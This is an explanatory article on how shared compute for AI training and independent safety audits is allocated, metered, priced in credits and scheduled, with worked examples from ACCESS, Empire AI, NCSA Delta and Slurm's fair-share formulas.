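# Shared compute for AI training and safety audits: how access is allocated, metered and paid for

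## What is shared compute, and who lacks it?

Shared compute is processing capacity for training and running AI models that many users draw on under common rules, instead of each buying their own machines. It includes public supercomputers, university clusters, machines that a few research groups maintain together, and commercial data centres that rent out chips by the hour. Much AI research outside the large AI companies depends on shared compute, including safety research and the work of independent auditors, who assess models from outside the firms that built them. How much these researchers and auditors can find out therefore depends partly on who may use a machine, for how long, and who pays.

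### Machines, jobs and hours

Most AI work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Manufacturers designed these chips to draw images, which takes many small calculations at once, and neural networks need much the same arithmetic. A server that holds several GPUs is called a node. Many Australian universities now prefer four GPUs per node, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025); nodes with eight are also common. A cluster is a set of nodes joined by a network.

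To run a program on a cluster, people usually submit a job, which is the program plus a request for resources, such as four GPUs for 24 hours. A scheduler, the software that decides which waiting job runs next and on which nodes, holds the job until enough GPUs are free. Operators measure use in GPU-hours, the number of GPUs multiplied by the hours they were busy. A job that keeps four GPUs busy for 24 hours uses 96 GPU-hours. Many operators convert GPU-hours into their own service units or credits.

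A GPU-hour is a rough measure of compute because chips differ in speed and memory. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a study of what academics can train on the hardware they have, puts the peak speed of the RTX 3090, a desktop chip, at 70 trillion operations per second and that of the A100, a data-centre chip, at 310 trillion. In the study, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would not train on a single A100, so someone with plenty of hours on one GPU may still be unable to do the experiment. Training would have taken 488 days on two A100s and 77 days on eight. The total falls from 976 GPU-days to 616 as the number of chips rises, presumably because the software has to do less work to fit the model into memory.

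### Training runs, evaluation runs and audits

In a training run, a program repeatedly feeds examples to a model, measures how wrong its output is, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The models in the study by Khandelwal and colleagues went through between 143,000 and 572,000 of these steps. Pre-training, the more expensive kind of training, starts with an untrained model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, usually on much less data.

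An evaluation run does not change the model's parameters. The model answers questions or attempts tasks, and the tester scores the results. This takes less computing per page of text than training, because the machine does not compute or store parameter adjustments, though a long series of tests can still be expensive. If the developer sells access to the model over the internet, the computing runs on the developer's chips, and the tester may not need GPUs. But the tester then has no direct access to the model itself, which rules out some kinds of research, as Gil and Jha (2024) point out in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, the report of a workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation.

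An audit is an assessment of a model or its developer by an outside party. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines auditing of leading AI companies as rigorous third-party evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, and third-party verification of their safety and security claims. Both require access to non-public information. How much compute an auditor needs depends on what they set out to check. An auditor may spend weeks on company documents and use almost no compute, or may need hundreds of evaluation runs and some fine-tuning.

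### How people get access

Under a granted allocation, a researcher applies to a programme and receives a fixed amount of machine time for a set period. ACCESS, a US programme funded by the National Science Foundation, works this way. Allen and Taufer (2026) explain in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that a small request suited to a first project gets quick approval, while a large one goes through competitive review. The researcher pays nothing for the hours but has to say in advance what they are for. Gil and Jha think this requirement is awkward for AI research, where a failed experiment may change the direction of the whole project.

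A dedicated cluster is a set of machines reserved for one group or purpose. Gil and Jha report that some academic AI groups have pooled their hardware into one, and that a few of these alliances agree to give priority to research areas with conference deadlines approaching. Dedicated clusters give groups reliable access to computing, but they need upkeep. In many groups this falls to graduate students, who replace failing machines and update software when they could be doing research.

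Pay-for-service means buying time at a price per unit of use, from a public centre or a commercial cloud. It is the quickest way for anyone with money to get compute, but it is expensive over long periods. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while a five-year reservation of the same machine on Amazon's cloud service cost about $650,000. The purchase figure excludes electricity and staff, so the real difference is smaller, but buying would still be cheaper for a laboratory that keeps its GPUs busy. An auditor who needs eight GPUs for one month would probably spend less by renting.

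The arrangements overlap in practice. Australian universities, for instance, run clusters where some GPUs are open to everybody and others belong to particular research groups.

### How large the gap is

In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academic AI researchers about the compute they could use. They circulated the questionnaire for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels that link several universities. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions in various countries responded, about 60% of them PhD students. The questions were about the compute available to one person or project, not the total a department owned.

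The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents had four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Asked to rate their access from 1 to 5, 66% chose 3 or lower, though a 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted to. Forty-one percent said their cluster could not run one job across several nodes, which limits the size of model they can handle. One respondent reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs.

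The survey had only fifty respondents, all volunteers, and people who felt short of GPUs had more reason than others to respond. Respondents' circumstances also varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs in one computer and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national pool for all the country's universities, which the researchers found would hold 10,000 data-centre GPUs. The results reflect conditions in the spring of 2024, when only a tenth of respondents could use the H100, then the newest data-centre chip.

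The same researchers estimated how much training four GPUs can do in a few days. They timed a few training steps of Pythia, a family of openly published language models, on each kind of hardware, using the best software settings they could find, and extrapolated to a full run.

| Model size (parameters) | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day |
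| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 32 days |

Khandelwal and colleagues regard this as good news, with some justification. The one-billion-parameter Pythia model originally took 64 GPUs three days to train, or 192 GPU-days, and their settings cut that to 72 GPU-days. On four A100s, the settings shorten training from 41 days, which is more than almost any respondent could get, to 18. But the table also shows the limits of academic training. A seven-billion-parameter model takes a month on the best machine in the study, and Pythia was trained on little text by later standards. OLMo-1B, which is similar in size to the one-billion-parameter Pythia, was trained on ten times as much.

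Later sources report similar numbers of chips. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, but a few projects used so many that the mean was 46. Only about one paper in six stated a count. When the researchers checked 140 papers against their first authors' accounts, 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported and 15% had used fewer. Some of the additional GPUs were used for unpublished experiments. Four is therefore probably too low for the work behind a typical paper.

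The chips have improved a good deal. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Among papers that reported their hardware in full, the median set-up rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the peak speed of four A100s. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

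A fourteenfold rise in five years is far slower than the growth in the compute companies use. Allen and Taufer write that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months, a pace that amounts to about 4,000-fold growth in five years. The first figure measures hardware speed and the second measures the total arithmetic in a training run, so an academic project on chips fourteen times as fast would have to run them about 300 times as long to keep up. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none that came from academia. Allen and Taufer still cite the survey of 50 for the state of academic access in 2026.

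Public provision fills some of the gap. The United States began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which lends computing to researchers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University estimated that the pilot's first six resources equalled about 5,000 H100s. That is half the size of the pool planned for Swiss universities alone, and it had to serve applicants from every field that uses AI. A campus facility typically has a few hundred data-centre GPUs, according to Gil and Jha, while the company clusters that some academics use through internships and joint projects have hundreds to tens of thousands. Researchers who use company clusters cannot always publish their findings.

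The shortage is also uneven among universities. Allen and Taufer compared 146 US universities with very high research activity and found that median spending on computing research was $6.1 million at those in states that qualify for a federal programme to build up research capacity, and $14.9 million at the rest. The large research universities also account for most use of the national machines. Safety researchers and auditors do not appear as a separate group in any of these figures, and those who work at small non-profit organisations have no campus cluster.

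### Whether compute is what holds researchers back

A larger, earlier survey suggests that most researchers have more pressing concerns than compute. In mid-2022, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed AI researchers in the United States using a list of about 31,000 addresses, mostly of people who had published at leading conferences and journals. They received 410 complete and 123 partial replies, and two-thirds of the complete ones came from academics. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills were rated very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project by 90% of respondents, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also said that they had turned down or abandoned projects more often for lack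 of data or people than for lack of compute.

Academics and industry researchers differed little, even in the GPU-hours they reported for their most demanding project, although academics may have used slower chips. A longer 2023 CSET report has the same findings, but it doesn't independently confirm them because both publications draw on CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*.

Other answers in the same survey suggest the opposite. About 76% of respondents had revised a project at least "sometimes" in the previous two years because they lacked compute. Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their needs had outgrown their access. The respondents who used the most GPU-hours were also the most worried about the future, especially the academics among them.

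In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita suggested that academics with little compute did not feel constrained because they had long since settled into subfields and projects that need little. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". The workshop that Gil and Jha chaired saw the same habit more negatively, describing researchers as "resigned" to whatever work was feasible. A survey that asks people what limits their present projects will therefore miss the projects they never considered.

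The date also matters, because the survey closed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hao and colleagues found that foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers at eight conferences in 2022 and 35% in 2024. Gelles and colleagues said that compute does constrain progress on such models, but judged that this affected a small minority of researchers. That minority has surely grown, even if many of the newer papers only fine-tune or test a model that somebody else trained.

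Chen and colleagues asked whether papers with more GPUs have more influence. For each paper, they took the largest set-up it reported and multiplied the number of GPUs by the chip's theoretical peak speed. This measures the hardware's capability but not how long anyone used it. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers by this measure had 84% to 90% of all reported capability but received only 27% to 32% of citations. After adjusting for topic, year, venue and team size, they found that a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. Capability accounted for less than half a percent of the variation between papers.

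GPUs and influence are weakly correlated, and Chen and colleagues don't call the link causal. Only 38.5% of the papers gave enough detail for the calculation. A more serious limit here is that every paper in the collection was finished and published. Hao and colleagues looked at 613 papers that one conference had rejected or whose authors had withdrawn them. These papers had used somewhat less compute on average, with a very similar spread, but their authors had also found enough GPUs to do the work.

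Together, the findings fit an ordinary doctoral student who has four GPUs for a few days at a time, as in the 2024 survey. She picks a question that four GPUs can answer. Asked what is holding up the project, she cites a lack of good data or of a colleague who knows the method. Her paper does about as well as one from a richer laboratory. The findings don't show what she would have studied with 400 GPUs.

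Much safety research can adapt in the same way, by working on small open models. Auditors have less room to adapt. The size of the job depends on the model they are examining, and they cannot substitute a smaller one because their findings have to hold for the system that people actually use. Unless the audit runs on the developer's own machines, auditors of large models are therefore closer to the heavy users in the 2022 survey, who worried most about compute, than to the majority who had arranged their work to do without it.

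## How is use of a shared machine metered?

On most shared clusters, the operator records what each job reserves and for how long, converts that into a charge, and subtracts it from a balance the project received in advance. Each operator chooses its own unit and rates, so the same experiment can use a small part of one allocation and all of another.

### One job, from request to charge

Delta is a GPU supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Each project has one account for GPU time and another for time on ordinary processors (CPUs). According to NCSA's *Job Accounting*, a guide for Delta's users, researchers can list these accounts to see how many hours the project received and how many remain.

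Each job request specifies the account to charge, the number of GPUs and processor cores, the gigabytes of memory, and the maximum run time. The scheduler calculates how much of the account's balance the job would use if it ran for the full time requested. If the balance is too small, the job stays in the queue with a code giving the reason. Other waiting jobs from the same project can also block a job that the balance would normally cover. The head of the project then has to apply for a supplement.

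When a job ends, the system logs its running time, the number and type of GPUs, the cores and memory, the user's name and the charge. NCSA's sample log, from April 2024, includes a session on one A40, a less powerful chip than the A100. The session lasted 1,372 seconds, or 0.38 hours, and was charged 0.38 units. NCSA therefore charges for the time a job runs, even if the user requested more. However, if a user's balance covers only 30 hours and they request 48 for a job that needs 20, the job may never start.

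The log also gives a rate for each job. An A100 cost one unit an hour in an ordinary job and two in an interactive session, where the user types commands and waits for the results. With small variations, operators use this formula:

charge = units reserved × hours × machine rate × priority factor

The units reserved are the cores, GPUs or nodes that the scheduler sets aside for the job. The machine rate is the number of service units charged per hour for each one. The priority factor is 1 for an ordinary job and higher for a job whose user accepts a larger charge to start sooner.

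A core-hour is the use of one processor core for one hour, and a node-hour is the use of a whole node for one hour. AMD's *Node-Hour Estimates*, a guide for researchers applying for time on its machines, gives the example of four nodes running for 25 hours, which use 100 node-hours. A service unit can stand for a core-hour, a node-hour or a GPU-hour, so readers need to know which machine a figure in service units refers to. An hour on one of Delta's CPU nodes uses 128 units because the node has 128 cores, while an hour on a node with four A100s uses 4 units because the GPU account is metered by GPU.

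A job can be charged for more GPUs than it requests. Each GPU comes with a share of its node's cores and memory, and a job that takes more than that share may leave a GPU that nobody else can use. NCSA's *Job Accounting* for DeltaAI gives the example of a job that requests one GPU and 300 gigabytes of memory, and receives and is charged for two GPUs. Each GPU comes with 120 gigabytes, so 300 gigabytes would seem to require three.

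Some operators keep less detailed records. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* reports that one cluster had supplied 246 GPU-years of computing, but the cluster's accounting software records only that a job used a GPU, not which model. The university therefore has to estimate the value of the work from the mix of chips installed at the time. Such records are not enough to work out how much arithmetic a particular project did.

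### Why idle GPUs cost as much as busy ones

NCSA charges for what a job reserves, whether or not the job uses it, and this is normal practice. At the University of Delaware, a user who leaves an interactive session open for two hours and runs code for two minutes is charged for two hours. While one job holds a GPU, nobody else can use it, even if it is idle. If operators charged only for busy time, a group could hold 64 GPUs all week in case it needed them, without being charged for the time they sat idle.

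Jetstream2, a research cloud based at Indiana University, applies the same reasoning with more levels of charge. Its users start virtual machines, which are simulated computers that each occupy part of a physical server and run until someone stops them. Jetstream2 charges the full rate for an active machine even when nobody is logged in. It charges 75% of that rate for a suspended machine and 50% for a stopped one, because both still take up server space that another user could have. Only shelved machines incur no charge.

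Jetstream2's basic rate is one unit per hour for each virtual processor core, or two on machines with a GPU. The largest A100 machine on its 2024 price list costs 64 units an hour. Over a week, that machine would use 10,752 units if left active, 8,064 if suspended and 5,376 if stopped. Reports of use can take 12 to 24 hours to reach the national accounts, so somebody who forgets to shelve the machine may lose another 1,500 units before they can see the mistake in their balance.

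Charging for reserved time suits training runs, which keep the GPUs busy. It suits manual testing of a model less well, because the GPUs do little while the tester reads a reply and thinks of the next question. Eight hours of this on four GPUs still counts as 32 GPU-hours. Safety researchers can reduce the waste by preparing questions in advance and running them as a batch, unless each question depends on the last answer.

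Users are also charged for most failed jobs. NCSA considers refunds for jobs that failed for reasons beyond the user's control, and asks for the job numbers and output files as evidence. A researcher whose own code crashes after 20 hours would presumably get no refund.

### A worked example

Empire AI, a consortium of research institutions in New York State, publishes a full set of rates. *Service units and allocations for Alpha+Beta* (Harrison, 2025) lists one service unit for a GPU-hour on the Alpha machine and two for a GPU-hour on Beta. Priority doubles the charge and shared access halves it. Storage uses 8.333 units per terabyte per month, up to 100 terabytes. The rates apply until a third machine, Gamma, begins operating around June 2027.

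Suppose a project trains a model on 64 Beta GPUs for 48 hours, which is 3,072 GPU-hours, and stores 20 terabytes of data and saved copies of the model for three months.

| Item | Calculation | Service units |
|---|---|---|
| Training run, ordinary queue | 64 × 48 × 2 | 6,144 |
| The same run with priority | 64 × 48 × 2 × 2 | 12,288 |
| Storage | 20 × 3 × 8.333 | 500 |

Harrison expects an average project to receive about 20,000 units a year, assuming each institution divides its 700,000 units among 35 projects. The training run would use 31% of that, or 61% with priority in the queue, so the project could do three such runs a year without priority but only one with it.

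Spread evenly over the year, 20,000 units would keep 2.3 Alpha GPUs busy. A group with an average share of Empire AI can run a 64-GPU job for a weekend and then use nothing for a month, which it could never do with two or three GPUs of its own. This is a strong argument for sharing, provided that the groups don't all need the machine at the same time.

An hour on Beta uses twice as many units as an hour on Alpha, so a job uses fewer units on Beta only if it needs less than half the GPU-hours it would need on Alpha. Storage uses few units in this example, but keeping 100 terabytes for a year would use 10,000 units, half of an average project's allocation.

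Empire AI does not charge for storage above 100 terabytes, but lends it for fixed periods when it has room on its disks. In Harrison's example, a project needs a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) for three months and is charged 10,000 units for the first 100 terabytes. At the published rate, 10,000 units is the charge for a full year, and the charge for three months would be 2,500.

### When the balance or the period runs out

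Empire AI does not charge a project more than its allocation. A project that has exceeded its allocation moves to a free, low-priority queue, where the scheduler can interrupt its jobs to make room for others, and Empire AI asks it to reduce its stored data. Projects with units left cannot use this queue. According to Harrison, the policy is meant to let projects end smoothly, keep the machines busy and encourage people to use their allocations promptly. Users with no allocation at all eventually lose access.

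NCSA is stricter. If a project's balance doesn't cover a job, the job stays in the queue until the project gets more time. A group with one more evaluation to run at the end of a study could still finish it on Empire AI, slowly and with interruptions, but on NCSA's Delta it would have to wait for a decision on its request for more time.

Allocations also expire. Purdue RCAC's *Get Access to Anvil*, a guide to a supercomputer at Purdue University, gives the usual terms for machines in the national ACCESS programme. An allocation linked to a research grant can last as long as the grant, and others last 12 months.

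The operator of Expanse, a machine at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, deletes files in the temporary storage area 90 days after the allocation expires and keeps no backups, according to ACCESS's *SDSC Expanse CPU*. Researchers have to copy model weights and logs elsewhere before then if they want others to be able to check their results.

### Credits as a common currency

ACCESS coordinates machines that belong to many centres, each with its own service units. It makes most of its awards in credits, which researchers exchange for time on a machine of their choice. ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator* describes the credit as a "currency" worth about one core-hour or one gigabyte of storage, though the amount varies by machine and a GPU-hour requires far more credits. ACCESS requires every centre to set an exchange rate for each system it offers. The very largest projects instead receive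 awards in the units of particular machines.

Credits let a researcher request time on a machine but don't guarantee it. To exchange them, the researcher picks a machine, enters an amount and submits the request. ACCESS's *Use credits* explains that the centre running the machine may approve, change or decline the request, depending on whether the machine suits the work and has time available.

Zwicky Transient Facility's *ACCESS allocation management*, written by a group of astronomers for its own members, recommends justifying a request for computing time in one or two sentences. The sample request is for 5,000 GPU-hours on Expanse to process about 56 million light curves, which record how an object's brightness changes over time. At a quarter of a second per curve, the work would take about 3,900 hours, but the group asked for more because some of the data needed extra memory, which raises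 the charge. In the group's experience, ACCESS prefers several moderate exchanges of credits for computing time to one very large one. Unused time can be converted back into credits.

### What 1,000 credits buy

Exchange rates vary widely because the units differ. The University of Michigan's *Getting Started with the NSF ACCESS Program* says 1,000 credits convert to 7 GPU-hours on DeltaAI or 10,000 service units on Launch, a cluster at Texas A&M University. Purdue's guide equates 400,000 credits with about 6,000 GPU-hours or 334,000 core-hours on Anvil. The core-hour figure may be out of date, since Jin (2024) announced a discounted rate of one credit per core-hour from 19 November 2024. The table combines these rates with Jetstream2's. Centres can change these rates at any time.

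| Machine and unit | Credits per unit | Units for 1,000 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, service unit | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Anvil, core-hour | 1 to 1.2 | 835 to 1,000 |
| Jetstream2, core-hour without a GPU | 1 | 1,000 |
| Jetstream2, hour on the largest A100 machine | 64 | 16 |
| Anvil, A100-hour | 67 | 15 |
| DeltaAI, GPU-hour | about 140 | 7 |

The 3,072 GPU-hour run in the Empire AI example would use about 205,000 credits on Anvil's A100s and roughly twice as many on DeltaAI. ACCESS gives its smallest projects at most 400,000 credits, which would cover the run on Anvil but might fall just short on DeltaAI. DeltaAI's chips are faster, though, so the same experiment would need fewer hours there.

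GPU rates vary less than they appear to in the table. An A100-hour costs nearly the same on Anvil and Jetstream2, which different universities run. Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI* directs requests for less than 11,250 H100-hours, "roughly 22,500 equivalent A100 hours", to the ACCESS tiers that stop at 1.5 million credits. That works out to 133 credits per H100-hour, close to Michigan's figure, and 67 per A100-hour, the same as on Anvil. Researchers will find few bargains among ACCESS GPUs at these rates, so speed, memory and availability are a better basis for choosing.

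### Adding up use across machines

The programme's managers also need a common unit, because they cannot add GPU-hours on one machine to node-hours on another. They use the ACCESS credit equivalent, which *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage* (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024) defines as one CPU-hour on Expanse. Use of every other machine is converted at that machine's exchange rate, so a thousand A100-hours at 67 credits each count as 67,000 credit equivalents. The conversion uses a fixed base rate for each machine and ignores temporary discounts, so that a discount does not make a machine appear less used.

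White and colleagues put the use of ACCESS machines in 2023 at about 2.6 billion of these units for jobs submitted to a scheduler and 120 million for cloud machines. Between September 2022 and December 2023, about 10% of users accounted for about 90% of the computing used by scheduled jobs. The average GPU job had roughly tripled in size over ten years, which the researchers think is probably due to AI software.

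The reliability of such totals depends on the exchange rates behind them. XSEDE, the programme that ACCESS replaced, had a unit with a firmer basis, because its exchange rates came from measured speed. ACCESS XDMoD's *Data catalog* defines the unit as one CPU-hour on an early national cluster, with conversion factors from the results of Linpack, a benchmark that measures how fast a machine solves a large set of linear equations. Linpack is a narrow test, and a poor guide to AI work because it demands more precise arithmetic than neural networks need.

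The credit equivalent depends on rates that each centre sets. White and colleagues say it allows comparison between machines with different computing power per core, but this is true only to the extent that the rates reflect that power. A total in credit equivalents is closer to a sum of spending at list prices than to a count of arithmetic operations. If the centres had priced GPU time at half the present rates, GPUs would account for a much smaller share of measured national use, even with the same jobs.

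### How the rate directs demand

Researchers often cannot tell which machine will suit a project until they have tried it. Boerner, Deems and colleagues (2023), in *ACCESS*, give this as the reason for using credits as a common currency, which lets people explore several systems before they settle on one. Credits also partly answer Gil and Jha's objection to fixed plans, because researchers can change machines halfway through a project, although they still need an award large enough for the whole project.

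Centres can use the exchange rate to attract or discourage users. In July 2024, Jetstream2 (2024) halved the charge for its A100 machines, from four units per core-hour to two, to encourage use. The cut suggests that the chips had been standing idle. If so, the old rate was too high, and researchers elsewhere may have been queueing for similar hardware. In March 2025 the programme gave all centres a tool for changing their rates, and ACCESS's *Announcements* recommend using it both for underused machines and for those in high demand. Boerner and colleagues had also suggested lowering rates when energy is cheap.

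If a centre holds a sale, a user could buy hours at the discount and later convert them back into credits at the full rate. An early ACCESS design document anticipated this and proposed that centres should be able to check whether a user had paid a reduced rate before approving a transfer. It also proposed a cheaper allocation for jobs that the operator may interrupt. This would suit evaluation runs made up of many short, independent tests, which lose little when interrupted.

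A rate that is too low does more harm, because people then have no reason to leave the best hardware to those who need it. Chameleon, a public testbed for computer science experiments, hardly varied its charges for a decade while it added many new kinds of hardware. It then introduced a scale from 1 unit an hour for a basic server to 16 for a server with four A100s, to encourage people to take no more than their experiments required (Chameleon, 2025).

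The University of Oxford's *ARC Accounting* still has a flat rate, which counts any GPU as eight CPU cores. Oxford's credits are core-seconds, so ten hours on one GPU uses 288,000 credits. Caltech's *Rates* charges 10 core-hours for an hour on a V100, a chip from 2017, 120 for an hour on an H100 and 156 for an hour on an H200. If old and new GPUs are charged at the same rate, anyone who knows the difference will ask for the new ones, which are then rationed by queueing when they should be rationed by price.

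Operators disagree about what the rate should be based on. NCSA's *Delta Allocations* ties the charge for each GPU on Delta to its relative cost, whereas AMD sets its factors by capability and availability. Harrison notes that cost can itself mean several things, such as the cost of delivering an hour or the price of the same hour in a commercial cloud. These measures can lead to different rates for the same chip. If a chip was expensive to buy but few people want it, the operator should set a low rate to keep it busy but a high one to share the bill fairly.

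A GPU's speed depends on the job, although speed would be the natural measure for researchers. Purdue RCAC quotes a claim that the H100 outperforms Anvil's A100 "by as much as nine times", while Illinois Computes counts an H100-hour as two A100-hours. Delta charges three times as much for an hour on an H200 as for one on an A100, according to ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU (Delta GPU)*.

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated training times that fall at the lower end of this range. An H100-hour was worth 2.7 A100-hours for their model with 6.9 billion parameters, but only 1.5 for the one with 160 million. If an H100-hour costs twice as much as an A100-hour, the H100 is cheaper for training the large model and the A100 is cheaper for the small one.

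No single rate can be right for both, so a budget that gives only a number of GPU-hours is incomplete. An auditor with 3,000 GPU-hours on A100s may get less than half as much done as one with 3,000 on H100s. Before exchanging credits for a long series of tests, it is worth timing a few of them on each machine and multiplying the time by that machine's rate. A test that takes 30 minutes on one of Anvil's A100s costs about 33 credits, and DeltaAI would be cheaper only if it finished the same test in about 14 minutes or less.

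## What decides when a job runs?

An allocation sets how much machine time a project can use, but not when. A researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours left may still wait days for eight GPUs, because other people are entitled to the same hardware. The scheduler ranks the waiting jobs, starts those at the top as GPUs come free, and fits smaller jobs into the gaps. For anyone with a deadline, the operator's ranking rules can matter as much as the size of the allocation.

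### How the scheduler ranks jobs

Many research clusters run Slurm, a scheduler that the company SchedMD develops. Slurm can start jobs in the order they arrive, but by default it gives each one a priority number. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* lists nine factors that can enter into this number. The main ones combine like this:

priority = (age × weight) + (fair-share × weight) + (size × weight) + (class × weight)

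Each factor lies between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the weights. Age is the time a job has waited, and by default it stops adding points after seven days. Size is how much of the machine the job requests, and larger jobs score higher unless the operator reverses the rule. Class is a priority level the operator gives to certain users or kinds of work. Fair-share compares a group's recent use of the machine with its assigned share.

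Arias's *The Empire AI Alpha Fairshare and Performance Model* lists the weights that set job priority on Empire AI's Alpha machine: 50,000 for fair-share, which reflects recent use, 10,000 for age, which is time in the queue, and 5,000 for job size. A job that has waited long enough to reach the maximum age score gains 10,000 points, as many as it would gain if its group's fair-share score were 0.2 higher. In a sample listing in NC State University's *How Job Priority Works*, one job has 75,000 points for fair-share and 2,100 for age. On both machines, recent use counts for much more than time in the queue.

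Before comparing these numbers, Slurm looks first at jobs that are allowed to interrupt others, then at jobs with a reservation, and then at the rank of each partition, which is a queue with its own nodes and limits.

### How small jobs fill the gaps

If the scheduler followed the ranking strictly, a large job at the top would leave free GPUs idle until it had enough to start. Backfill avoids this by running smaller jobs in the meantime. Suppose the next job needs 64 GPUs, 40 are free now, and the other 24 will be free in six hours. A four-hour job on eight GPUs can start at once because it will finish before the large job needs them, but an eight-hour job has to wait because it would delay the large job.

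Slurm backfills a job only if doing so doesn't delay the expected start of any job ranked above it. Expected starts depend on the time limits that users set, so SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide* stresses the need for reasonably accurate limits. NCSA doesn't charge extra for requesting too much time, but a three-hour job submitted with a 48-hour limit won't fit into most gaps in the schedule.

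According to ICER's *How Jobs are Scheduled*, jobs below a certain priority at Michigan State University can lose their place to backfilled jobs, but jobs from groups that bought into the cluster never fall below that priority. Short jobs also have fewer gaps to run in when a few AI training jobs hold much of a GPU partition for weeks, according to ADMIN Magazine's *Mixed Workload Scheduling*.

### The fair-share formula

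SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives Slurm's original formula, in its simplest form, as:

F = 2^(−U/S)

U is the group's fraction of all recent use of the machine, S is the fraction the operator has assigned to the group, and F is the score. A group that has used exactly its share scores 0.5. The table shows the scores for a group with a 10% share.

| Fraction of recent use | U/S | Score |
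|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.06 |

With Empire AI's weights, the difference between 0.71 and 0.25 would come to about 23,000 points, more than twice what a job can gain by waiting. The heavier user's jobs would still run whenever the others had nothing in the queue.

U measures a group's fraction of total use, not of total capacity. A group that runs jobs over the holidays, on GPUs nobody else wanted, can therefore have a low score in January.

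Slurm discounts past use by a half-life, which is seven days by default, so 1,000 GPU-hours count as 500 after a week and 250 after two. Operators can choose another period. Edmon (2022), in *Question about fair share*, wrote that Harvard's research cluster used the classic formula with a half-life of 30 days.

The same discount applies to everybody's past use, so a group that stops running jobs recovers its priority only if others keep running theirs. Suppose total use stays constant and a group with a 10% share stops after reaching 20% of recent use. Its portion of recent use falls to 10% after one half-life and 5% after two, so its score rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 0.71. Two half-lives take two weeks with the default setting and two months with Harvard's.

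At Arizona State University, a user's fairshare score does not depend on other users. According to ASU's *Slurm Fairshare Score*, the score halves for every 10,000 core-hours (or the equivalent on other hardware) that the user has run, and past usage counts half as much with each week that passes.

Users can also have a low score without running anything. In one of SchedMD's examples, two people belong to an account with a 10% share, and one of them has used 25% of the machine. The other has never submitted a job but scores only 0.125, mainly because of the colleague's usage.

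Slurm has used a newer method, Fair Tree, by default since 2019. According to SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*, the method divides share by use and compares the results one level at a time. It might rank departments first, then the labs in each department, then the people in each lab. A user's score depends only on their place in the final ranking, and everyone in a higher-ranked department comes ahead of everyone in a lower-ranked one. Caltech's *Fairshare & Job Priority* gives the example of a group with 4.8% of the shares and 32.8% of the use, for a ratio of 0.146. A ratio below 1 means the group has used more than its share.

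The two methods rank groups at the same level in the same order, since both depend on the ratio of use to share, but Fair Tree's scores move in jumps. When Kadlof (2022), in *Understanding fairshare factor*, asked other Slurm users to explain how the scores of several accounts were changing, Ewan Roche of the University of Lausanne replied that with only two accounts competing, the result flips whenever one passes the other. A small job can therefore lower a group's priority a lot if it puts the group just behind a rival.

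### A cluster without budgets

The Kempner Institute, a Harvard centre for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, gives its researchers shares of a cluster but no fixed budget of GPU-hours. In guidelines for the 2024–25 academic year, the Kempner Institute (2024) assigned 70% to the labs of its directors, its investigators and the associate faculty who had helped pay for the machines. Graduate students got 12%, research fellows 11%, other associate faculty 6% and undergraduates 1%. The Kempner Institute (2023) had previously given 80% to faculty labs, 12% to graduate students and 8% to fellows. A committee can change the shares as needs change.

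Faculty who want a larger share can contribute at least $300,000 to the year's equipment purchase. Someone who pays for 5% of a 144-GPU purchase gets a share equivalent to 7.2 GPUs, but no GPUs are set aside for them and their jobs get no priority. The institute says this is because giving one user priority keeps others off the GPUs.

Under Kempner Institute's *Fair Use and Prioritization Policies*, a lab's share is an average over several months, so the lab may not have exactly that share at any given moment. Members of a lab share one score, so a student in a busy lab may wait because of what other members ran. Graduate students and fellows can also belong to separate pools that give each person their own fair-share allocation, according to FASRC's *Kempner Institute Partitions*. When Kempner users leave GPUs idle, other users of Harvard's research cluster can run jobs on them until a higher-priority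 job arrives, according to Kempner Institute's *Access by FASRC Users*.

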